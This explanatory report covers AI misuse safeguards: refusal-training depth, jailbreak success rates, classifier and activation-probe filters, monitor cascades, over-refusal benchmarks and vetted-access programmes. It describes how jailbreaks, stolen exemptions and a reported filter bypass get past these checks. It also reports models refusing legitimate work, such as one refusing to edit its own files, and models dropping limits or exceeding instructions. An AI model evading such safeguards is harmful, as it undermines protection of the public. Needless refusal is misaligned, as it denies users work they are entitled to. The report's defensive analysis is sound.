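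Refusal training can also affect some parts of an answer much more than others. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probabilities of its first few tokens (words or parts of words), for example by making the model almost certain to open with "I'm sorry". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training had acted mostly on these first tokens in Gemma and Llama 2, two families of open-weight models from Google and Meta. If a harmful answer got past its opening, the training did much less to stop the rest.

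Several later projects have tried to make the training affect more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents the training examples in stages. In a test on 200 unsafe answers, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The models were also better at resisting attacks that get past the opening.

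*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) detects harmful answers from the model's own internal state, which shows more clearly that the content is harmful as the answer gets longer. This signal is hard to read from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer could insert the marker to recheck an answer partway through, though only on a model it runs itself.

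Deliberative alignment may also help, because the model considers the policy before it writes the first word of its answer. But it doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models. Qi and colleagues studied models that are now old, and it isn't clear how shallow the safety training of today's frontier models is.

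### When customers train the model further

Further training can weaken refusals in hosted models as well as open-weight ones, because some developers let customers fine-tune a private version on their own examples.

In February 2026, Anthropic described its checks on customers' fine-tuning among the baseline protections for its less capable models. It filters the customer's data for harmful material, then runs automated tests on the finished model to see whether its safety training has held up. It switches these checks off in a very small number of cases. It negotiates these exceptions one by one and considers them only for especially low-risk uses. The test of the finished model seems the more important check, since data that looks harmless could still change how the model behaves. As another protection, Qi and colleagues suggest limiting how far fine-tuning can shift the first few tokens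 of an answer.

### Refusals without filters

Current models refuse most harmful requests that people make openly. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without its production filters, using single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests did nothing to further the harm. The figure rose to 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, where Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) with safety guidance. These instructions, about a page long, cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%. A business that builds on the API doesn't get them and would have to write its own.

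Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on the API than the other four recent Claude models in the comparison, which scored between 96.3% and 97.1%. Most of its shortfall against Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic marks such answers strictly, and some public health workers would probably approve of this one. But a model trained to find the most useful thing it can safely add will sometimes add too much, so the same habit of refusing the main request and then helping with something close to it would be more worrying in biology.

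Refusing reliably is harder in long conversations. Anthropic tested this by having another Claude model play a user who gradually steers the discussion towards harm. The new model did about as well overall as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but worse on biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before the user's aim was clear, and sometimes abandoned a limit it had already set. Anthropic says that the system prompt and its production safeguards reduce these problems.

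Refusal training alone does much worse against people who are trying to get around it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that widely known universal jailbreaks could bypass the refusals of most current models that lack filters like its own. Without such filters, Anthropic expected people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons to have "a relatively easy time" getting sustained guidance. The three papers it cites date from 2023 and 2024, so its claim about current models is based partly on the company's judgement.

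In tests reported in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with no filters, so the model's own training stopped about one in seven. With the first generation of filters, 4.4% succeeded.

Refusals have improved since then. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. The two companies used different attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an 8.5% failure rate is still high when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person making 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a similar one. An amateur weapon-maker is also likely to need dozens of answers. But an attacker loses very little when a request is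 refused, and refusal training alone doesn't stop them from trying again.

### Refusing too much

Over-refusal is when a model declines a request that it should have answered. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, measures both over-refusal and harmful answers. It pairs more than 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts, covering weapons, political violence and crime, with harmless prompts on similar topics. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains usable harmful information. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, so a score of 15 doesn't mean that 15% of attacks succeeded. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

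| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.61 | 2.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

These older models suggest a trade-off between risk and over-refusal, but not a fixed one, since Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both, with a risk score of 30.41 and an over-refusal score of 13.16. Among the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60, roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ranking gives only risk scores for these newest models, so it is harder to tell whether they make fewer needless refusals.

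In Fortress, Scale AI counts a response as harmless if a filter blocks an adversarial prompt, but doesn't count it as an over-refusal if a filter blocks a harmless prompt. A model behind an overcautious filter could therefore look good on both measures.

A newer benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), counts refusals from the whole service, including its filters. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target. One task, for example, is to design a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin, depending on the version. The researchers sent each of the 141 prompts to 19 models, five times per model. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

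The models that refused most often weren't necessarily the best at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this with Youden's J, which is close to 0 if a model refuses both kinds equally often and reaches 1 if it separates them perfectly. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests. A high J isn't always desirable, because the benchmark's main prompts are meant to be legitimate research. Someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, may be working on a treatment.

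When Weidener and colleagues tested protein-design requests, Anthropic's services were far more likely to refuse than other companies'. But when Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without production filters on sensitive but acceptable requests, the model refused none of them on the API and 0.34% on claude.ai. The two tests used different models and prompts, and Anthropic is unusually cautious about protein design. Filters probably also explain much of the difference. Nearly all the Anthropic refusals in Weidener and colleagues' test had the same reason code, which looks more like a few standard messages than case-by-case decisions by a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's safeguards, including sessions where the block was justified.

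Over-refusal can be more disruptive during a long task, because refusing one step may stop all the later work that depends on it. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do machine-learning research, found that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own working files for suspicious third-party code, refused to edit them and made no progress. The researchers added a general note to all models' instructions to prevent this.

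Reducing one kind of error can still increase the other. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

### Using context

Unlike a filter, a model can respond to a doubtful request by asking a question, answering the safe part, or explaining what it won't do and why. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a piece of work is for before starting. A legitimate user can answer and carry on, whereas someone blocked by a filter may not know what triggered it.

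A model's own judgement also depends more on context than a filter does. Weidener and colleagues gave five models the same biology prompts under four different system prompts. Depending on the system prompt's wording, refusal rates varied by less than 7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by between 27 and 87 points for those from other companies. The small variation for Anthropic's models is what one would expect if a filter was making most of the decisions.

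This flexibility is useful if the context is true. A hospital laboratory can get fuller answers by explaining what it does, but someone who falsely claims to work in one can get them too, and the model usually can't check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

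## How do the filters around a model work, and what do they cost?

Filters work separately from the model they protect, so the developer can retrain a filter without changing the model. A person who has persuaded the model to help still has to get past the filter.

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built to stop universal jailbreaks.

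### From written rules to a working filter

Building the filter starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the filter should block and what it should allow. (Unlike the principles in Constitutional AI, these rules train only the filter.) In the chemistry example, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and forbid help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics is essential for keeping false positives down, because without it the filter has little basis for separating dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry.

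A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training, to write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. To get more examples, it translates and rephrases these, applies known jailbreak styles, and has a model invent new attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless conversations. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that filters improved with more training data and with a larger underlying model.

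The original design had two filters. The input filter reads the whole prompt and makes one judgement. The output filter makes a new judgement after every token of the answer, estimating

P(the complete answer will be harmful | tokens 1 to t)

The service stops the answer at the first token where this estimate passes the threshold. Harmless answers still appear at normal speed.

The software around the filter has to work too. During testing, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a response, which made one attack seem to beat the whole system.

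### The 2025 results

The figures that Anthropic published in 2025 come from two different systems. The first was a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for commercial use.

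The second system used a smaller filter model, a longer list of permitted topics and a set of rules about chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It also cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, as mentioned earlier. But it was not tested in the 3,000 hours of human attacks, so the paper doesn't show that one filter had both the robustness seen in that test and this low overhead.

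The 0.38 figure is also rough, because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. As for robustness, Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each filter added, using a random tenth of the prompts from the human attacks. A model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding the output filter as well cut it to 0.5%. The input filter accounted for most of the reduction, but the output filter still stopped three-quarters of the remaining harmful answers.

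### Judging the question and the answer together

Each of the original filters had a blind spot, because an answer can look harmless without the question it responds to, and attackers learned to exploit this. Their attacks often made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored only 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Because the loss varied this much between attacks, a better attack might weaken the model very little.

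Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input and output filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the conversation along with the answer as the model writes it. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. But running a larger model over all output made the filtering 50% more expensive.

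The next step was a cascade, in which a small model screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the small model only leads to a second check, so it can be set to flag content readily, and it passes on about 10% of traffic. Since the small model costs roughly a third as much to run as the larger one, the cascade costs about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of what it would cost to run the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for about 77% of the cascade's cost, so any further saving had to come from the first stage.

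Cunningham and colleagues found that saving in the main model's own computations. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The probability of harm is then 1 / (1 + e^−z). Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds little computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter model would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

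Training the probe takes care because the label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, whose opening may be innocent. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. They then give each position a weight proportional to e raised to its averaged score. If three positions in a harmful conversation score −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight, so training barely pushes the probe to classify the first two as harmful. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. This suits a system in which one alarm is enough to end an answer.

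In the final system, the probe watches all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate filter model. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The probe and the filter model work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate filter model's scores than two such filter models' scores did with each other. Reading activations instead of text therefore seems to be one way to make layers' failures overlap less.

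| System | Filtering cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Computational overhead has fallen sharply, to about 1% when the final system guards Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the previous-generation system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

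The evidence on robustness is encouraging but rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not get the model to answer all eight questions. At the previous generation's rate they would have found about four, so some of the difference could be luck. Across the three newer systems, attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

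### OpenAI's two-stage monitors

OpenAI also uses a first stage that needs little compute and a second that needs more, but its first stage sorts by topic. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, a fast classifier checked whether each user message, call to an outside tool and final answer was related to biology. If so, a reasoning model assigned it to a threat category. The most serious category was weaponisation, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. The second was high-risk dual-use biology, such as meaningful help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent. The third was general scientific explanation, which the monitor let through.

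OpenAI published the recall and precision of each stage. Recall is the share of the relevant content that the stage catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard test that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. OpenAI said that it had favoured recall over precision, and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

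A cascade like this saves money, but it blocks a dangerous request only if both stages flag it, whereas separate layers can each catch what the others miss. If OpenAI's two recall figures applied to the same requests and the errors were independent, the cascade would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of them. The true figure for ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher, given how hard the second test was. Anthropic's system has the same structure, since the separate filter model checks only what the probe sends on.

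A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a version that covers cybersecurity as well as biology. OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in Sol and Terra, the two most capable GPT-5.6 models. If the activation patterns suggest that a harmful answer may be coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks the answer. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers for each one.

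The whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in OpenAI's test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. In cybersecurity, checks on prompts caught 74.9% and checks on the model's output caught 79.8%. If the overall figure counts anything caught by either check, checking prompts as well as output added less than one percentage point. If the two checks had missed examples independently of each other, together they would have caught about 95%. The performance table has no precision figures, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests the system blocked.

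Developers can also run filters on a model's chain of thought. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. They are aimed more at the model exceeding its instructions than at misuse by the user, but they still interrupt users. They also depend on the reasoning being readable, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

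### Why most blocked conversations are harmless

Even a very accurate filter will mostly block harmless conversations if dangerous ones are rare enough. Take some invented numbers. A service handles a million conversations a day, of which ten are truly dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a day it stops

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 dangerous conversations

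999,990 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000 harmless conversations

So the service interrupts about 4,000 harmless conversations to catch nine or ten dangerous ones. Only about one blocked conversation in 422 is dangerous.

Raising the share of dangerous conversations caught from 95% to 99% barely changes this ratio, because it stops only one more every two or three days. Reducing false positives helps much more. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the filter would block about 500 harmless conversations a day, and one block in 54 would be correct. For half its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless conversation in 100,000. OpenAI's 64.7% precision also doesn't carry over to live traffic, because dangerous and borderline conversations are much rarer there than in its test set.

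The filter may still be worth using, because about four thousand people lose only a few minutes each, and one of the ten dangerous conversations might have contributed to a mass-casualty attack. But a block is very weak evidence against any particular user, so a developer can't close an account because of a single block, and investigating every block would give staff about 4,000 cases a day.

An average rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose 1% of the million conversations, or 10,000, are about biology, and all the false positives are among them. The overall rate is still 0.4%, but the filter now blocks 40% of biology conversations. Real filters' false positives do tend to cluster in scientific subjects. The extra refusals on chemistry questions in 2025 are one example, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the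 separate filter models did.

### The safety margin and the weaker model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company sets the threshold for its cybersecurity filter. Anthropic wants to block clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a search for security flaws that could serve either attack or defence. It then moves the threshold further to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

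The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks because they are close to harmful ones. It leaves room for error, since a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still be blocked. It also makes weak jailbreaks less useful, because an attack that shifts the boundary a little only gets answers to some of the requests in the margin. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any previous launch and blocked almost all biology requests.

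Anthropic passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. Users would hardly have tolerated such a wide margin if every block had meant a refusal. At launch, Anthropic said these "fallbacks" occurred in under 5% of sessions, which could still mean tens of thousands in every million. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic refused in the earlier tests, because one session can contain many requests, but the wide margin clearly catches far more.

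The fallback makes each false positive less harmful. Someone whose question about a blood test is wrongly flagged still gets the weaker model's answer, which may be just as good. The design is sensible as long as the weaker model can't give the dangerous help itself, which Anthropic has to recheck whenever it changes the fallback model. By August, flagged biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5.

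Switching models in the middle of a task doesn't always work smoothly. In Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5, the model scored zero on computer-use and business-workflow tasks where the safeguards intervened. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI leaves the switch to users, who can easily retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex.

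A developer under pressure may also widen a filter's already wide margin. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber filter, leading to the model's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though Anthropic maintains that the technique had reached only routine defensive work and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

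### Who pays

Computing cost was a serious objection to filters in 2025, but it no longer is, because it is now only around 1%. Filters now mostly burden people whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's.

The French article *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* reports that security researchers complained soon after the launch of Fable 5 that simple tasks such as analysing code set off its filters. The researchers thought the filters were matching keywords. Anthropic describes them as trained classifiers, but a classifier with a very wide margin may look much like keyword matching from outside. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking in biology became a running joke, with one observer quipping that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users had sessions stop partway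 through a task.

Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related biology requests on earlier models. It said it blocked far more on Fable 5 because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers and because its models could now do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. Without task-specific training, it outperformed specialised protein models. Anthropic pointed out that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

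A request often doesn't reveal which of these purposes it serves. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology.

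In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People can now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and health professionals can get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

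The change therefore helped patients, students and doctors more than the researchers whose work the filter obstructs most. The 85% figure also describes only how often the filter triggers. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give a miss rate before or after the change, so outsiders can't check whether the filter became much easier to get past.

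Anthropic loosened its cyber filter in September. *Made with Fable 5.1* tells users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop comes from a rule change rather than a more accurate filter, because Anthropic now lets anyone use the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model, even though many defenders do this work for a living.

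When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it warned that the checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but when software calls the model through the API, the task stops instead.

Business customers have also lost some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find and reduce false positives. Some companies previously had agreements under which it kept nothing. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, and let eligible customers use the models with no retention until that system is ready.

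Fable 5.1 kept the August arrangement for biology. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model, and Anthropic gives some vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 instead. A better filter may never be enough for professional virologists, because their requests are often the same ones an attacker would make.

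## Who gets a model with fewer safeguards, and how is that access controlled?

When a researcher and an attacker would send the same request, the developer has to look at who is asking. A network defender, for example, may need working attack code to prove that a flaw is real, but a filter that allowed such requests from everyone would be nearly useless. Trusted access relaxes the filter only for people the developer has checked.

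### One model under two names

Anthropic's main arrangement began on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model for defence. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike among the first members, along with more than 40 others. Anthropic gave members $100 million in credits so they could patch their own code before this model, or one like it, became widely available.

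At first, Anthropic restricted what members could tell outsiders. In May it let them warn others who might have the same weaknesses, as Babu (2026) reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. In June it admitted 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic didn't name them, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those given access.

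A week later Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which had broad filters, was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber filters lifted, was available to Glasswing members. The 5.1 and 5.2 versions kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, and Mythos 5.2 costs the same, so a Fable customer needs only approval to get it. The two models perform alike wherever the filters don't intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable.

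Anthropic relaxes only the safeguards that interfere with a Mythos user's work in their field. A security team approved for cyber work, for example, still gets the ordinary biology filters. Biologists have a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has moved more slowly. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August 2026 that the first participants had just joined the program, which the company developed with the US government.

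The government has also influenced which countries get access. An order about foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend both models in June. With the government's approval, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In September, it was still offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed wider access with officials.

OpenAI started with individuals in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, announced in February 2026. Users could verify their identity so that less of their security work would be blocked. Companies could apply for whole teams, and OpenAI kept its more permissive models for people it invited. Its range now includes a GPT-6 Cyber model. In August 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described a special access programme for life scientists. Approved users could get detailed answers about dual-use work, but the system still blocked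 help with weaponisation. Google's framework allows a similar approach, since it lets the company count a narrower release as a safeguard.

### The rules for security work

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered one level of reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three new tiers, all of which include Mythos. The help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the rules.

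| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

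Vetting gets stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and supply evidence such as a security certificate or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers documents it can verify with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

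In the upper two tiers, an approved company can give access only to people on the team it named in its application. Administrators count towards the user limit. If the company exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within it.

Anthropic also restricts what approved users can do. The default approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm needs separate permission for each service it sells to clients. It can apply to offer a "managed service", in which its own staff use the model and clients see only the finished work. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model themselves. It bans some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

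Defense Access also requires multi-factor authentication, and customers must replace API keys (the codes that let software use an account) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, this tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks on staff, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants attest that they have these controls, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

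Approved users normally have to let Anthropic keep records of their traffic so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance in return for unfiltered models. But customers who already have an exemption from data retention don't have to allow this record-keeping for internal work. Anthropic plans a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud, and once it is ready, the customer's staff will by default do any human review. That could work well against a rogue employee, but it is a poor check on a company that is itself dishonest.

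Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, though this only helps if someone notices the misuse.

### Ten thousand exemptions

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains the fullest public figures on the scale of trusted access. They cover an older arrangement, which granted exemptions from the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons on models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

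One major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Anthropic also offered unfiltered models on the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks. It was willing to serve any authorised user there if it had the capacity, and noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances. These users must work on isolated networks from approved locations, so they are much easier to supervise than ordinary customers.

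The number of exemptions matters because each one is another possible way around the filters. Take an invented figure, and suppose that every exempt account has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of being used by someone who intends serious harm. If the accounts are independent, the chance that this happens to at least one of n accounts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3% with 300 accounts and about 63% with 10,000. This assumes the accounts are independent, but one break-in at a company could expose many of them together. The true rate may also be far lower. Even so, a vetting process that is adequate for a few hundred people may not be for ten thousand.

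On November 19, 2025, Anthropic stopped giving large organisations blanket exemptions. It still reviews each organisation's security as a whole, but now exempts only individual employees who demonstrably need it. At a pharmaceutical company, for example, a virologist might get an exemption but an accountant might not. That month Anthropic also began assessing whether an organisation's activities, or its planned use of Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

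Moving from an organisation-wide exemption to individual ones reduces the number of accounts worth stealing, and should make it easier to work out who was responsible if something goes wrong. It does less about an employee who needs the exemption for work and also wants to misuse it. There can also still be many individual exemptions, as with the 10,000 at one company.

### How the controls could fail

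An attacker might exploit an exemption by getting approved as a trusted customer or by using someone else's access, for instance with a stolen API key. Anthropic judged this "overall unlikely, though not implausible". It monitors how trusted customers use the models and pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys, especially those of organisations with exemptions. It expected to grant more exemptions over time, so the risk will grow unless the vetting improves.

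A stolen exemption is valuable because it removes the filters for the kinds of request it covers. The attacker then faces only monitoring and the model's refusal training, which is much easier to get past than the filters. Replacing keys every week helps most against attackers who need the model for months, and less against someone who wants one working exploit and may get it in an afternoon.

Insiders are harder to stop because they have a real job and ID and a plausible reason for asking. Background checks may find a criminal record but can't predict what someone will decide to do later. The best defence is probably to compare people's requests with the work they are supposed to be doing, a comparison their employer can make better than Anthropic can.

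Checking identity at scale is difficult even for ordinary accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one researcher who reportedly used an automatically generated account to reach Claude from an unsupported region through virtual machines in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military and civilian institutions. An ID check would probably have stopped the automatically generated account, but it would do little about the shared platform, because Anthropic's customer is the platform and Anthropic may not know the scientists who use it. This is also why the cyber programme is so reluctant to let approved firms pass the model on to their clients.

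Nationality is even harder to verify. When the June order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company shut out everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

### Who gets left out

Vetting favours organisations whose credentials are easy to check. A large company applying for Red Team Access can often point to a certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. A small testing firm without an established credential needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised qualifications and proof of recent work. Independent researchers, however skilled, can't apply for this tier.

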